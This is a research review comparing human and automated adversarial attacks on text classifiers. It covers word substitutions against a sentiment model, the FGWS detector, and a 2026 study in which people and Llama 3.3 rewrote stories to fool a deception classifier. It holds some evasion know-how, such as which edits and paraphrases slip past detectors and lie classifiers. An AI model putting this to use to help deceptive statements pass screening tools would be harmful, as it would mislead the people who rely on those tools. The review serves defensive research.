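People succeeded on 83 reviews and BAE on about 73. How strongly this difference supports a human advantage depends on how many reviews both succeeded on. If both succeeded on 40, people alone succeeded on 43 and BAE alone on 33, a split that chance would easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.30). If both succeeded on 70, people alone succeeded on 13 and BAE alone on 3, which would be fairly good evidence for a human advantage (*p* ≈ 0.02). The paper doesn't report the overlap, so readers can't run this test from its tables, but they should be able to run it from the published texts.

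A paired test still treats the attempts of one person as independent. A *mixed model* can allow for both people and reviews:

log-odds of success = attacker type + difficulty of the review + skill of the person

The first term is the quantity of interest, such as the average difference between people and BAE. The model estimates how much reviews vary in difficulty and how much people vary in skill, and widens or narrows the interval accordingly. The skill term applies only to the human attempts.

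The 2021 data contain little information that such a model could use. Each review went to only one person, so a failure could mean either that the review was hard or that the person was unskilled at the task. The algorithms' results on the same review can help distinguish these explanations, but TextFooler and SememePSO succeeded on nearly every review, so their results provide almost no information about difficulty. Giving each review to two or three people would solve this, provided that the researchers keep each person's attempts separate.

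The naturalness ratings have a similar problem. Mozes and colleagues treated 675 altered texts as independent, although they came from at most 170 reviews. They also subtracted each text's rating from that of its original, so if three generous raters gave an original 5 when most readers would give it 4, all five attacks on that review would seem to lower naturalness by an extra point. Comparing the human version directly with BAE's version of the same review removes this shared error. A mixed model of the individual ratings could also account for strict and lenient raters, and it would not require dropping texts with an average of exactly 3.0.

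Pfründer and colleagues followed much of this advice in 2026. Each person made only one attack, on one statement, which removes the correlation between attempts by the same person. Their main model allowed for differences between statements and between topics. Statements accounted for about 22% of the variation left after accounting for the attacker and the type of statement, so the analysis needed to consider which text was under attack. They also registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to switch measures of success after seeing the results. Switching is tempting when people rank third on one measure and last on another.

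People need practice to become good at word substitution, so collecting only one attack per person is expensive. Training 170 people to attack one review each takes far more paid time than training 43 people to attack four each. Whether the extra independence between attacks is worth the money depends on how much people differ in skill, which a pilot study could estimate.

### How many reviews a new study would need

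Pfründer and colleagues used a *power simulation* to choose their sample size of 330 attacks per attacker. For a word-substitution study, researchers would first assume plausible values, such as valid success rates of 28% for people and 35% for BAE, and some variation between people and between reviews. A program then generates a full set of results from these assumptions and runs the planned analysis on it. The program repeats this a thousand times, and the share of runs that detect the difference is the study's *power*. If the power is too low, the researchers add people or reviews and run the simulation again.

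If all attempts are independent, a study needs about 690 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 28% and 35%. It would need about 1,150 for the same chance of detecting the observed difference in attack success between people and BAE (48.8% against 43.0%). With 170 reviews, the chance of detecting that difference was only about 20%. Pairing reduces the number of reviews needed and repeated attempts by the same people increase it, so a simulation would give better estimates than the simple formulas used here.

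Claims of similarity also require large samples. Even if the true difference is zero, a study needs about 190 valid successes from each attacker to show that their texts differ in naturalness by less than 0.3 standard deviations. At a valid success rate of 28%, people would have to attack around 680 reviews, four times as many as in 2021.

### The missing second dataset

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2021 experiment, or a second dataset in which recruited participants attack given texts by substituting single words. In 2022, Mozes and colleagues called their data the only existing dataset of this kind. The findings in this section therefore rest on one group of 43 people, one kind of text and one target model.

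You and Lowd came closest to producing another, but they published only a pilot with themselves as participants while waiting for ethics approval for a full study. The full study would have had three people work independently on each text, which would have shown how much success depends on the person. They hoped to collect at least 2,000 adversarial examples and also planned to use abusive comments, where it may well be harder to change one word without changing the label. They don't seem to have published any results from the full study.

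## Which words people change

In the 2021 experiment, people needed about 11 queries for a successful attack, while the algorithms needed hundreds or thousands. Mozes and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2022 to find out how people did this. They paired each replaced word with its substitute and compared the 1,303 pairs from people with the 6,811 from the algorithms. They included both successful and failed attacks, but only if raters had found that the text kept its original sentiment.

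| | People | Genetic | BAE | TextFooler | SememePSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times as common the original word was | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12 | 11 |
| The same difference as Cohen's *d* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean cosine distance between the two words | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Replaced words with a sentiment value | 22.9% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Substitutes with a sentiment value | 20.7% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 14.2% | 20.8% |
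| Where in the text the changes fell | Start and end | Evenly | Evenly | Start and end | Start and end |

### Word frequency

Mozes and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the target model's training reviews and compared the logarithms of these counts. The first row of the table shows the average differences converted back into ratios, and *Cohen's d* gives the same differences in standard deviations. All the attackers tended to choose rarer words, such as replacing "annoying" with "galling", but people did so least.

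When people substitute words, the difference in frequency between the original word and its substitute varies widely around the average. If these differences followed a bell curve, about 58% of people's substitutes would be rarer than the original word and 42% would be more common. For TextFooler, about 83% would be rarer.

The simplest explanation is that people choose words they use themselves, while an algorithm uses whatever words are on its list. TextFooler replaced "good" with "buen" and "be" with "sont", which few people would try in an English review. Some of the human figure may also come from people replacing words with their opposites, which are often about equally common. "Bad" to "great" is among the five human pairs with the smallest difference in frequency.

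An attack can produce rare words even if its search doesn't favour them. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) tested four attacks, including one that replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms. On IMDb reviews, this random attack had the largest frequency gap of the four (*d* = 1.6). PWWS also uses WordNet but chooses the synonyms that most affect the classifier, and its gap was smaller (*d* = 1.0). The rare words therefore seem to come mainly from the synonym list, since most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

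An algorithm's settings also affect how much rarer its substitutes are than the words they replace. In the 2020 study, the words that Genetic replaced were typically 16 times as common as their substitutes, compared with 4.5 times in the 2022 analysis. The 2022 analysis used the faster version of Genetic, which has stricter rules, and left out texts whose sentiment had changed.

### Closeness in meaning

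Mozes and colleagues measured how similar each original word was to its replacement using the cosine distance between their vectors in a counter-fitted embedding. *Cosine distance* is one minus cosine similarity, so a smaller number means closer vectors. Among the automated attacks, only Genetic produced word pairs that were closer than those people produced.

But roughly two-thirds of the human pairs came from failed attacks, judging by the separate averages for successes and failures. The human average was 0.44 in failed attacks and 0.52 in successful ones, not far below TextFooler's 0.58. Close synonyms may be less likely to fool the model.

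TextFooler's average distance of 0.57 is also puzzling, because at its default setting TextFooler rejects any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no distance should exceed 0.5. Mozes and colleagues write that TextFooler uses the same embedding as their analysis, but the two sets of vectors presumably differ. The ranking of attackers doesn't depend much on the embedding, because an ordinary one gave almost the same averages (0.46 for people and 0.56 for TextFooler).

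The analysis left out pairs in which either word had no vector. These were 24% of the human pairs and 42% of BAE's, whose substitutes include word fragments. Words with a small distance between them also aren't always synonyms, since one of SememePSO's five closest pairs is "positive" and "negative".

The order changes when whole texts are compared. Mozes and colleagues also used a sentence encoder to measure how far each altered review was from its original. Among successful attacks, BAE's reviews were the closest to the originals (a distance of 0.022, compared with 0.043 for people), even though its substitutes were the furthest from the words they replaced. BAE changed the fewest words, and it uses a sentence encoder to filter its candidate substitutes.

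### Words that carry sentiment

For the next measure, Mozes and colleagues checked every word against a sentiment lexicon, which scores words by how positive or negative they are. They conclude that people target sentiment words more than automated attacks do. Pfründer and colleagues go further, citing the analysis as evidence that people know which words convey sentiment.

The figures for replaced words only weakly support either claim. People's 22.9% differs significantly only from BAE's 16.5%, and SememePSO, which has no information about film reviews, reached 21.8%. Mozes and colleagues don't report how many words in the unaltered reviews have a sentiment value, so we can't tell how strongly any attacker favoured such words.

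The substitutes differ more. People put in nearly as many sentiment words as they took out, while TextFooler put in over a quarter fewer and BAE about three-quarters fewer. People may have been trying to keep the tone of the review, as the instructions required. But the lexicon probably misses many rare words and fragments, which would lower the algorithms' counts even if readers would see sentiment in those words.

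The measure also does not distinguish substitutions that preserve a word's sentiment from those that reverse it. People replaced "awful" with "terrible" and "idiotic" with "excellent", and both count as replacing one sentiment word with another. Raters found the overall sentiment unchanged even in the text with the second substitution.

### Position and order

People made more of their changes near the start and end of a review. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers may pay more attention to these parts. However, TextFooler and SememePSO also made more of their changes there, although neither processes text from left to right. Reviewers often give their verdict in the opening or closing lines, which would explain the pattern in all three cases.

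BAE's changes were spread evenly through the text, although it ranks words in much the same way as TextFooler. Mozes and colleagues call this perhaps the most interesting result on position. BAE's failed attacks might explain it. A greedy attack that keeps failing works down the whole ranking, so it changes words throughout the text. The published averages imply that about 80% of BAE's replaced words came from failed attacks, while nearly all of TextFooler's came from successful ones. Plotting only the successful attacks would test this explanation.

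People's edits at the start and end changed the model's confidence about as much as edits in the middle, so their preference for those positions doesn't explain their efficiency.

People's edits had their largest effects in the first six iterations. The later decline could reflect filler edits or a shortage of ideas, but it could also reflect which reviews were left. If the analysis stops at the first successful version, a review whose label someone flips on the third try is missing from the average for the tenth, so the later averages would come mostly from difficult reviews. Tracking only the reviews that lasted at least 15 iterations would remove this effect.

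### Two conclusions about saliency

Mozes and colleagues found a negligible correlation between a word's saliency and how early people replaced it (*r* = −0.05). They write that this provides no additional evidence for using saliency in automated attacks.

But attacks on more salient words succeeded more often (*r* = 0.26), and within individual iterations, higher saliency went with a slightly larger drop in the classifier's confidence (*r* = 0.12). The researchers conclude that these results further support using saliency in automated attacks, and that people "tend to utilise word saliencies".

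Neither correlation shows whether people preferred salient words. The first compares only words that people replaced. Someone who replaced the ten most salient words in random order would have a correlation near zero, despite following the colours closely. The second relates saliency to whether an edit worked, and saliency accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success (0.26²). A direct test would compare the saliency of replaced words with that of words left alone, but Mozes and colleagues don't report this comparison.

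Another task provides better evidence that highlighting influences where people edit. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to edit hotel reviews to change a classifier's prediction of whether they were genuine or fake. Participants had three minutes per review and weren't allowed to change the experience it described. Different groups saw words highlighted by different methods of estimating which words mattered to a BERT classifier. If people had ignored the highlights and spread their edits evenly, about 20% of their first substitutions would have fallen on the top 20% of highlighted words.

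| Source of the highlights | First substitutions that fell on the top 20% of words | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | Not reported | 15.0% |
| LIME, which approximates the classifier around one text | 67.2% | 14.4% |
| Integrated gradients, which uses the classifier's gradients | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| A simple model trained to imitate the classifier | 47.1% | 32.2% |

The group that saw LIME's highlights edited the highlighted words most often but changed no more predictions than the group without highlights. Highlights can therefore attract edits even when they don't help people change predictions. The effect may be smaller for film reviews, because people already know which words express an opinion, whereas they are poor at recognising fake hotel reviews. Some participants might have edited the same words without highlights.

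In the 2021 experiment, the saliency colours may partly explain how often people changed sentiment words and why they favoured the start and end of the text. The colours don't explain the choice of substitutes as easily, since they mark important words but don't suggest replacements.

### From a pattern to a strategy

The sentiment filter removed a larger share of the human attacks than of the automated ones, probably including many that reversed the review's opinion, so the 22.9% may understate how often people replaced sentiment words. The analysis reasonably describes edits that keep a review's sentiment, but not everything people tried.

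The number of word pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,303 human pairs came from at most 43 people, but the tests treat every pair as independent, so the habits of a few people could look like a general human strategy. The published statistics for the frequency test also imply about 12,000 pairs, compared with 8,114 in the rest of the analysis. Mozes and colleagues don't explain the difference.

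An experiment could separate people's vocabulary from their way of searching. Researchers could ask people to suggest substitutes for every word in a set of reviews, without showing them the classifier's output, and then have TextFooler choose from those suggestions. If TextFooler then chose words as common as those human attackers choose, the frequency pattern would come from vocabulary. If it also needed far fewer queries, much of people's efficiency would come from having better candidates.

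### Detectors that look for rare words

The difference in word frequency could matter for defence. The 2020 paper by Mozes and colleagues describes *frequency-guided word substitutions* (FGWS), a detector that relies on attackers choosing rare words. It replaces each word below a frequency threshold with the most common similar word it can find, if that word is more common than the original. It then runs the classifier on both versions and flags the text as adversarial if:

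confidence in the predicted label before replacement − confidence in the same label after replacement > γ

The researchers set the threshold γ so that the detector flags no more than 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set.

In one example, PWWS altered the text "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" by changing "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". The classifier labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced both rare words and happened to restore the originals, and the classifier returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points, which is a strong sign of an attack.

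On IMDb reviews with a RoBERTa target, FGWS caught 81.5% of Genetic's successful attacks and 76.4% of PWWS's, but wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) reports accuracies of 80% to 90% for FGWS on four datasets.

A human attack may be harder for FGWS to catch. If an attacker replaces "dullest" with "simplest", and "simplest" is common enough in the training reviews, FGWS will leave it alone and the classifier's confidence won't fall. But people often change several words, and FGWS may reverse the prediction by replacing a single rare one. An average gap of 0.2 standard deviations therefore isn't enough to work out how many human attacks would escape detection.

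Nobody appears to have tested FGWS on human word substitutions. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) compares it with other detectors only on attacks by algorithms. The closest evidence is in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), where Yoo, Jang and colleagues found that FGWS does worse against BAE and TFAdjusted because it relies on rare words. Their own detector instead checks whether the classifier's internal representation of a text is unusual compared with those of its training texts. It separated altered from unaltered texts better than the other methods in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, but these attacks also came from algorithms.

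As an easy first test, researchers could run FGWS on the roughly 40 valid human successes and on TextFooler's successes in the published 2021 data, using the same false alarm rate for both. If FGWS caught half of the human attacks, the margin of error would be about 15 points, which is wide but still small enough to distinguish 50% from the roughly 80% that FGWS achieves against Genetic.

### Attacks built on the human patterns

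Mozes and colleagues hoped that studying people would lead to more efficient algorithms, but no later attack appears to have used the patterns they reported in 2022. More recent attacks get their substitutes from other sources. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), for example, compares its word-substitution attack with two others. One asks a language model to replace words with synonyms and retries up to 20 times, and the other uses counter-fitted embeddings. A language model may well choose common words that fit the context, as people do, but nobody designed these attacks to copy human edits.

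Making an algorithm prefer common words probably won't work on its own. In preliminary experiments for the 2020 paper, Mozes and colleagues allowed attacks to use only substitutes that were as common as the original words. The attacks became much weaker because they had too few candidates. An algorithm that copies this human pattern would therefore need a better source of substitutes, perhaps a language model that takes the whole review as input. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 dataset is probably too small to train such an attack, but it could guide the design. Researchers could add one human pattern at a time, such as a preference for common words or for sentiment words, and check whether it lowers the number of queries per valid success.

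## The 2026 experiment with people and a language model

In the experiment that Pfründer and colleagues published in October 2026, people and a language model rewrote whole statements instead of replacing single words. They could merge, cut or reorder sentences, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of word-substitution attacks.

The target model classified short personal stories as truthful or deceptive. Some attackers received a true story and tried to make the classifier label it deceptive, while others received an invented story and tried to make it pass as true. Both groups had to keep the core facts recognisable.

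One invented story describes taking a niece out for waffles. The classifier called it deceptive with 84% confidence. It called one person's first rewrite truthful with 78% confidence, and still called the language model's first rewrite deceptive, but with only 50.4% confidence. The person's version has a lower-case "i" and sentences joined by commas, while the language model's ends with the wish to "create lasting memories". The person also changed an important detail by presenting the outing as "how one of our usual days together goes" instead of "a day in our life".

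### The task and the two attackers

The stories come from the Hippocorpus dataset. Some people wrote about an event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Other people then received a summary and made up a story to fit it. The "lies" in the experiment are these stories invented on request.

Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on 4,542 of them. It labelled 78% of the other 505 correctly. Attackers received only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, which left 262. This cutoff made the starting confidence similar across stories, which matters because a label given with 55% confidence takes a much smaller change to flip than one given with 90%.

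The human attackers were 330 Prolific users who were fluent in English. Each attacked one story for GBP 9 an hour, and the median time was 26 minutes. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, also made 330 attacks, and received the same instructions as a prompt. After each attempt, both received the classifier's label and confidence for the original and for every version so far. An attack ended when the label changed or after ten attempts, and the version that moved the confidence furthest counted as the result. The experiment showed no saliency colours, so each submitted version required one query for both.

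The researchers preregistered four predictions. They expected both attackers to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, and people to be better than the language model at making truths look like lies. They also expected people to need fewer attempts than the model, both overall and when disguising truths.

They ran a simulation based on a pilot with 386 attacks and estimated that a study of 456 attacks would have a 93% chance of detecting that the gap between people and the model depended on the direction of the attack. After exclusions, 501 attacks remained, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

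### Success in each direction

The counts for people in the next table follow from the published percentages and totals.

| Attack | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth made to look like a lie | 48 of 92 (52.2%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) |
| Lie made to look like the truth | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 145 of 160 (90.6%) |
| Both together | 117 of 223 (52.5%) | 150 of 278 (54.0%) |

People and Llama did equally well in the bottom row, which combines both directions, but people were far better at disguising truths and far worse in the other direction. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance. For disguising truths, a rough 95% interval is 42% to 62% for people and 2% to 10% for Llama.

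The tie in the bottom row also depends on how many of the stories were lies. People succeeded about half the time in both directions, so the mix hardly affects their average. Llama's average depends on it almost entirely:

Llama's average = 90.6% × share of lies + 4.2% × share of truths

Llama would have averaged 47% if half the stories had been lies and 73% if 80% had been lies. It would have tied with people if about 56% had been lies, which is close to the 55% among the 262 stories available to the attackers in the main experiment.

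The 90.6% rate matters to a liar who wants to get past a screening tool, and the 4.2% rate matters to someone who wants to discredit another person's true account. Word-substitution attacks could also succeed at different rates on positive and negative reviews, so studies should report the two rates separately.

The changes in confidence follow the same pattern. When disguising truths, people lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label by an average of 34 percentage points, and Llama lowered it by 9. When disguising lies, people lowered it by 39 points and Llama by 59. The two attackers did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.085), but the effect of direction on the difference between them was highly significant.

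### Two measures of damage that disagree

Pfründer and colleagues report that people reduced the classifier's performance more than Llama did, as measured by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true story a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the human attacks and to 0.77 after Llama's. The intervals for both later figures exclude 0.5, so the prediction that the attacks would reduce the classifier to guessing was wrong.

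Accuracy shows a different pattern, at 48% after the human attacks and 46% after Llama's. The two measures differ because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Llama made most lies score above 50% for truthfulness, but its attacks stopped as soon as they passed that threshold. The true stories it failed to disguise mostly kept much higher scores, so truths still tended to rank above lies. A classifier that required 80% confidence before accepting a story as true would catch many of these lies again, at least until attackers started aiming for 80%.

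The baseline AUC of 0.86 is also wrong for this comparison, because it covers all 505 test stories, including those the classifier got wrong. Before the attacks, the classifier had labeled every attacked story correctly with at least 80% confidence, so every true story scored above every false one and their AUC was exactly 1. Both attackers therefore lowered the AUC by more than the published comparison suggests.

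An AUC can be misleading when attacks alter only one class of texts, as Shill and Nandi (2026) showed in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a test of nine detectors of AI-written text. Inserting invisible characters into the machine-written texts seemed to improve one detector, raising its AUC from 0.752 to 0.996. When the human-written texts received the same characters, the AUC was only 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of them as machine-written at a threshold meant to flag 1%. The 2026 deception experiment avoided this problem by having attackers alter both truths and lies.

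### How many attempts each attacker needed

On average, people took 4.45 attempts to reach their largest change in confidence and Llama took 3.04, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference came mainly from disguising lies, where people took 4.21 attempts and Llama took 2.39. For truths, people took 4.70 attempts and Llama took 3.87, but the difference was not significant.

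This measure of efficiency is odd because it counts how quickly an attacker reached its best result, even if that result was poor. Half of Llama's attacks on truths never lowered the confidence by more than about four points, and achieving such a small drop in four attempts is not efficient. Among successful attacks, the researchers found no significant difference between people and Llama in the number of attempts needed to first change the label, after allowing for the direction of the attack.

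Successful attacks took people an average of 3.34 attempts and Llama 2.02. A fairer measure divides all attempts, including those in failed attacks, by the number of successes. If the averages held in both directions and every failure used all ten attempts, people needed about 12 attempts per success in either direction, while Llama needed about 3 for lies and well over 200 for truths. Some people may have given up before their tenth attempt, which would lower the human figure.

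### How much was just paraphrasing

Llama might have made lies look true without any strategy for deceiving the classifier, if the classifier rates Llama's usual style as truthful. To test this, Pfründer and colleagues ran a control in which Llama received the same statements and rules, but the prompt asked only for a paraphrase and did not mention truth, lies or a classifier. Llama wrote one version of each statement, and the researchers compared these with its first attempts in the main experiment.

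| Llama's first attempt | Plain paraphrase | Told to fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 35.4% | 53.8% |
| Confidence lost on lies | 32 points | 45 points |
| Truths that passed as lies | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The adversarial instruction raised Llama's success rate on lies by 18.4 percentage points, but asking only for a paraphrase already achieved 35.4%, about two-thirds of the 53.8% first-attempt rate with the instruction. A person who has a chatbot tidy up a false statement might therefore fool this classifier without intending to. Adversarial success rates for rewriting tasks are hard to interpret without such a baseline, and few studies seem to provide one. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, includes a review of robustness research that similarly criticizes studies of attacks on such detectors for not separating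 edits meant to evade detection from edits meant to improve quality.

The control covers only the first attempt, while the 90.6% figure allows up to ten. If Llama wrote ten plain paraphrases of each lie, and each had an independent 35.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99% of lies. The real figure must be lower, because statements differed greatly in how easily a paraphrase moved the classifier. Still, nobody knows how much of the rise from 53.8% to 90.6% came from the feedback and how much from repetition. Letting Llama paraphrase each statement up to ten times without feedback would provide the missing comparison.

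The study had no such control for people, which affects its main claim about them. The classifier had labelled the attacked stories with high confidence, so they probably contained unusually strong versions of the signals it had learned to use. Almost any careless rewording could weaken those signals and make truths look less true and lies less false. Success rates of 52.2% and 52.7% could therefore occur if human rewriting mostly scrambled the signals, whichever way people were trying to push them, or if people understood deception fairly well. A group of people who paraphrased the stories without knowing about the classifier would help to separate these explanations.

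### Whether people understand what lies sound like

Pfründer and colleagues favour the second explanation. They compared each original with its best rewrite on 30 features of language, most drawn from theories of lying. According to one of these theories, *reality monitoring*, memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail than invented ones, and fewer signs of reasoning. The reality monitoring score adds the percentages of words about perception, context and emotion, then subtracts the percentage of words about thinking.

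| Average change in the rewrite | People, lie to truth | People, truth to lie | Llama, lie to truth | Llama, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Words about thinking (percentage points) | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |

People moved both measures in the right direction for each goal, according to the theory, while Llama made its texts look more truthful whatever the goal. The researchers conclude that people have a working model of deception that they can't put into words, and that the language model defaults to the truth.

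The evidence about Llama is fairly convincing, since its rewrites of truths went the wrong way, but the evidence about people is weaker. Only 5 of the 30 features depended on both the attacker and the direction, and the two in the table are the only ones that people moved in opposite directions. Those two aren't independent, because words about thinking are part of the reality monitoring score. When people disguised lies, they mostly removed words about thinking. They don't seem to have added sensory or contextual detail overall, since the rest of the score, calculated by subtraction, fell by about 0.1.

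Scrambling could produce the same pattern. If the classifier was confident about a true story partly because the story contained few words about thinking, an arbitrary rewrite would tend to add some. The feedback could also have taught people which changes worked, and the analysis used the version that worked best. Repeating the analysis on first attempts only, which people wrote before seeing the effect of any edit, would remove the influence of feedback but would not rule out scrambling.

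Participants' own accounts give some evidence that deliberate strategies helped. One participant tried to sound callous, writing that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of passing away. Another removed the names of foods and used vaguer pronouns to detach the story from a specific memory. Of the 49 people who mainly described changing details, 36 succeeded (73%), compared with 34 of the 82 who described general rephrasing (41%). But people who had just succeeded may have been more inclined to credit a clever plan.

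Llama's explanations are much less useful. The researchers sent each request separately, so Llama wrote its explanation from a prompt that contained the original text and the best rewrite but not the other attempts. The explanation describes the difference between those two texts, and there is no reason to treat it as a record of how Llama produced the rewrite.

### The validity check and the unequal exclusions

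A rater can read an altered review and say which sentiment label it deserves, but can't label a story as truthful or deceptive this way, because the correct label depends on whether the event happened. Pfründer and colleagues therefore checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They showed 349 raters a story's summary with the original story, a human rewrite or a Llama rewrite. Raters scored from 1 to 5 whether the text followed realistically from the summary, and each text received about three ratings.

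The originals had an average rating of 3.56, compared with 3.66 for Llama's rewrites and 3.15 for human rewrites. Since only the human rewrites were rated significantly lower than the originals, the researchers removed the lowest-rated of them until the evidence for a difference dropped below a set level. They removed 70 human attacks and none of Llama's.

The rule made the groups more alike, but it didn't apply the same cut-off to every text. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, removing the lowest 24% of human rewrites put the cut-off near 2.7. About 18 of Llama's rewrites and 8% or 9% of the original stories would also have scored below that. The procedure stopped once the Bayes factor for a difference between the remaining human rewrites and the originals fell below 10. A value just under 10 is still evidence of a difference, so the remaining human rewrites probably fitted the summaries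 slightly less well than the originals did.

A summary is also an imprecise way to check meaning. It would not reveal a plausible false detail added to a true story if the summary didn't cover that detail. An original can score badly if shortening it removed an event that the summary mentions. That may be one reason originals averaged 3.56 here, while full-length invented stories averaged 3.89 in the group's 2025 study. Raters did not judge grammar or naturalness, although the instructions required both.

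The other large exclusion removed the 52 Llama attacks that included a version below the minimum length. An attack with ten versions has more chances to break this rule than one that succeeds on the first version, so the exclusion may have removed failed attacks more often than successful ones. The researchers also excluded 37 people who failed the attention checks.

The published success rates exclude 70 invalid human attacks and 52 short attacks by Llama, but an invalid rewrite is a failed attack. If all of these count as failures, people's overall success rate falls from 52.5% to 40% (117 of 293) and Llama's falls from 54% to 45% (150 of 330), so Llama has a modest lead instead of an approximate tie.

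The difference between the two directions is much more robust. If all 70 invalid human attacks had been attempts to disguise truths, people would still have succeeded on 30% of truths, compared with Llama's 4%. If all 52 short attacks had been failed attempts to disguise lies, Llama would still have succeeded on 68% of lies, compared with 53% for people.

### One language model chosen from three

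Llama 3.3 was chosen because it did better at the same task than two other language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The human participants were whoever signed up. The table shows by how many points, on average, each attacker lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The figures for people are adjusted estimates and those for the models are plain averages, but for Llama the two methods give results that differ by little more than a point.

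| Attacker | Lie to truth | Truth to lie |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 60.0 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 45.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.6 | 17.1 |

If Qwen had been the automated attacker, people would have done better than the model in both directions, and the reversal would have disappeared. Qwen was also almost twice as effective as Llama at disguising truths, so choosing Llama, the best model overall, meant choosing one that was particularly weak at half of the task. All three models did worse on truths than on lies, and worse than people on truths. The weakness therefore does not seem specific to Llama, though its size varies between models.

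None of the three models generated extended reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Pfründer and colleagues chose models with downloadable weights so that other researchers could reproduce the results. That is a good reason, but a stronger model might do better on truths. They suggest that training language models to be honest and helpful may have left the models without the cues needed to make truths sound deceptive. They didn't test this, but one way would be to compare a model before and after such training.

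The prompt is another possible cause. It was *zero-shot* (it contained no examples of successful rewrites), and it gave no advice about how lies differ from truths, whereas people have a lifetime of experience hearing lies. Adding a few successful human rewrites to the prompt, or a line suggesting vaguer details and more words about thinking, would show whether Llama can write this way when given such help.

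The group's 2025 study suggests that such information can help. Kleinberg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 262 invented stories to fool a simple classifier based on word counts. The prompt listed the ten word stems that most influenced the classifier, such as "ago" and "recent", and gave the classifier's current estimate of how likely the story was to be true. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, close to guessing. When the prompt instead asked GPT-4o to convince human readers by adding detail, accuracy was 63%.

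Human judges showed the reverse pattern. Rating how detailed the stories were helped them tell truths from lies when GPT-4o had rewritten stories to fool the classifier, but not when it had rewritten them to fool people. So a rewrite that fools ModernBERT may not fool a person, and the 2026 experiment didn't test whether it would. The 2025 study could not have found the weakness that Llama showed a year later, because it had no human attackers, allowed one rewrite per story and left the true stories unaltered.

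### One classifier, trained on one kind of story

ModernBERT's accuracy of 78% is ordinary for the field. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 classifiers and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Accuracy was about five points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

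ModernBERT's drop was much larger. It correctly classified 57% of hotel reviews, 51% of statements of opinion, 56% of statements about intentions and 59% of court transcripts, when guessing would get about 50% right. So it seems to have learned what separates remembered from imagined stories in Hippocorpus, rather than what lies have in common. An attacker who fools it has exploited those differences, and Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that people may have succeeded because their edits happened to match the patterns this classifier relied on. An easy first check would be to run the published rewrites through other classifiers trained on the same stories, such as the three that the researchers tried before choosing ModernBERT.

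### Whether the human attackers wrote the text themselves

A Prolific user could have pasted the story into a chatbot, and the study describes no check for this. The rewrites offer some evidence that most participants didn't. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell rewrites from originals using the 30 language features. The classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time for Llama's rewrites, but only 70% to 77% for the human ones. Llama used longer words and raised the reading level by seven to nine school grades, while people raised it by two to four. If most participants had used a chatbot with a similar style, their rewrites should have been easier to tell from the originals.

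This result can't rule out that a minority of participants used chatbots, or that some used chatbots with a plainer style. Running the classifier that detects Llama's rewrites on the human rewrites, and counting how many it flags, would give a rough lower estimate of chatbot use. The result also means that Llama's attack would be easy to spot for anyone looking for it. A deception detector could first check whether a statement looks like Llama's output, but it would also flag honest people who had a chatbot polish their writing.

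### Similar studies and what remains from 2021

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have people and a language model attack a classifier under the same instructions and budget. The most similar studies look at whether altered machine-written text passes as human. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set of about 16,000 texts, some of them AI-written and then altered by human editors, commercial "humanising" tools or language models, but the set was built to evaluate a detector, not to compare attackers. An earlier benchmark, *Beemo* (2024), found that machine-written texts passed as human more often after experts had edited them than after language models had. This fits the finding that a language model's rewriting leaves a recognisable style, though the experts were trying to improve the texts, not to make them pass as human.

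Compared with the 2021 word-substitution experiment, the new design fixes several problems and introduces or keeps others.

| Issue | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on meaning | Instruction for people, different filters for each algorithm | Same instruction for both |
| Budget | At least 15 versions for people, thousands of queries for some algorithms | At most ten versions for both |
| Hidden queries | Saliency colours | None |
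| Attacks per person | About four | One |
| Practice | Three preparatory tasks | None |
| Check on the label | Direct ratings of sentiment | Indirect, through a summary |
| Grammar and naturalness | Measured | Required but not measured |
| Target models | One | One |

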